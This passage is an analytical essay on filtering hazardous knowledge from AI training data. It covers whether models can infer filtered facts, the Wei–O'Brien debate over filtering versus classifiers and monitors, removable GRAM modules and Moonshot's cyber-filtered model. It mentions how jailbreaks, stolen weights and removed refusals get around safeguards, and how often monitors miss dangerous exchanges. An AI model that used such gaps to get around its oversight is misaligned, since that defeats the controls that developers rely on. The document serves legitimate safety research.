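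In other tasks, models saw only individual flips of a coin, or pairs of inputs and outputs from a mathematical function. They could often state the coin's bias or write out the function, but they failed to learn some functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both.

The city task is much easier than rebuilding a deleted subject. The model had thousands of consistent clues about each place, and it already knew Paris from pretraining. A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' online summary argued that fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a concept the model already had. Similarly, a model might conclude from thousands of diners' remarks that "Soup 50337" is a lentil soup, but this would not show that it could discover a recipe it had never seen.

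In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models could yet do this in ways that mattered for safety, because the problems they tested were simple and the results brittle. They expected the ability to improve with model size. They were judging GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their assessment is weak evidence about current models.

Newer studies have found more kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to pick risky options and could then report, when asked, that they were risky. It also covers models that adopted a fictional chatbot's habits after reading descriptions of it.

 

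*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to make inferences about later examples. Models can therefore draw conclusions that no training document states. The paper also cites evidence that models learn more from sources that the training data shows to be reliable. Its experiments, however, involve small hidden facts, such as a place, a habit or a rule, and not a hazardous subject that a developer had filtered out.

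The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to that case. They scored at chance when the answer options were hidden, which suggests that, without step-by-step reasoning, models of that size did not infer the missing biology from the other scientific text in their training data.

A model that appears to have inferred missing information may instead have learned it from fragments left in its training data. Rathi and Radford note that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was absent from their training data, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Researchers have to rule out missed fragments before concluding that a model inferred the information.

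Treutlein and colleagues deliberately excluded step-by-step reasoning, which may be the more powerful way to rebuild knowledge. How much reasoning can rebuild should depend on the kind of fact. A model could work out roughly how many lentils a pot of soup needs, but not the exact quantity in one particular recipe, so filtering should be better at keeping a recipe secret than at stopping a model from working out how to make good soup. Similarly, a result that scientists could learn only from an experiment is hard to deduce, although a model might suggest the experiment. None of these studies tested this argument.

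### Whether filtering is redundant

In early 2026, people disagreed publicly about these possibilities. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic and is not the Wei who co-wrote *Jailbroken*, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less if filtering left the model with no dangerous knowledge.

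Wei gave two main reasons for the decision. Filtering out only the most specific material had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might improve filtering, but it would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become more brittle as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when a new attack appears.

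Others drew a stronger conclusion from his post. Suppose a filter works perfectly, but an agent can still find the knowledge or work it out. The developer then needs to monitor the agent or train it not to use what it finds. If those safeguards work, they would also stop a model that had the knowledge all along, so the filter adds nothing.

That conclusion follows only if the other safeguards are nearly perfect. If a monitor misses one dangerous exchange in 100, and filtering leaves the model unable to help in half of those, half as many succeed. The benefit is smaller if users supplied the documents in most of the missed exchanges. Neither side offered figures on how often the two safeguards fail together.

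Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the argument assumes a closed model. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, so whatever is in its weights is available to anyone who removes the refusals. To avoid the loss to science, he suggested that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, give it to nearly all users, and train a copy further on the missing material for registered biologists.

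O'Brien also asked for evidence. Wei had not said how sophisticated Anthropic's filter was, how much harmless knowledge it removed, or whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with other biology text. In O'Brien's experience, replacing them prevents most of the damage to knowledge of ordinary biology. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks. The 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues fits Wei's remark about small effects but does not answer most of O'Brien's questions.

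O'Brien and Wei may disagree less than they seem to. A filter could remove facts that a quiz can measure, as in O'Brien's models, and still leave a much more capable model able to help someone, which was Wei's concern.

A similar question came up about GRAM, the method that stores each restricted subject in a removable module. A user might put enough virology in the prompt for an advanced model to derive dangerous instructions. In the discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, one respondent argues that removing the module still helps in this case, because the model has to read perhaps millions of tokens that it would otherwise not need. In a closed system, the developer can also see that material arrive and step in before the model answers.

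For closed models, this is a sound reply to the claim of redundancy, although no experiment supports it. A model that has to look up a recipe leaves a trail of searches and documents, whereas one that recalls the recipe leaves no such trail before it writes the answer. For open-weight models, only the extra cost remains, and it falls as computing gets cheaper.

By the autumn, O'Brien had moved some way towards Wei's view of what filtering can achieve. He worried that *Deep Ignorance* gave "too rosy" a picture and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. Unlike Wei, he concludes that developers of open-weight models, who can't fall back on classifiers, should invest in methods that stop a model from learning the target knowledge or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt.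 He expects this to require new science, not just more of the existing techniques.

### Facts and skills

Filtering also requires separating what the developer wants to remove from what the model should keep. This is probably easier for a narrow body of facts than for a general skill.

If a developer filters out the specialist literature on one family of viruses, the model loses details such as the results of particular experiments. It can still learn how cells work, how genes are inherited and how vaccines act, because many other documents explain them. Researchers who study that family would lose a useful assistant, but the model would remain useful for most of biology. *Deep Ignorance* supports this expectation, at least for small models and textbook questions, since its filter had little effect on performance in ordinary biology.

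Finding flaws in software is different. A programmer does it by reading the code, working out how it will handle input its author didn't expect, and noticing where the result differs from what the author intended. Repairing the flaw takes the same understanding and then a change to the code. A model that couldn't read code this way would be a poor programmer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general problem as open and warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.

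Moonshot, a leading developer, removed cyber-related data from its new model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills, AsiaOne reports. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It also outperformed its predecessor. Removing the data therefore lowered the model's score by about a tenth, which was less than it had gained from other improvements.

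This is what we would expect if skill at attacking software comes largely from skill at programming, but the model may also have had the skill before the filter was applied. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining may still be in the weights, and the filter could only limit what the model learned afterwards. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. The test also combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so we can't tell which of the two suffered.

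The GRAM experiments don't settle this either, although cybersecurity was one of the removable subjects. They measured only how well the model predicted text, and a model that predicts security articles badly could still spot a mistake in a program.

A better test would be to pretrain two coding models from scratch, one without security material, and give both the same training in ordinary programming. Researchers would then measure separately how well each model finds, exploits and repairs flaws. If the filtered model were worse than the other at exploiting flaws but not at repairing them, the two skills would be separable. O'Brien has said that separating them is plausibly difficult, but that he once thought the same about biology.
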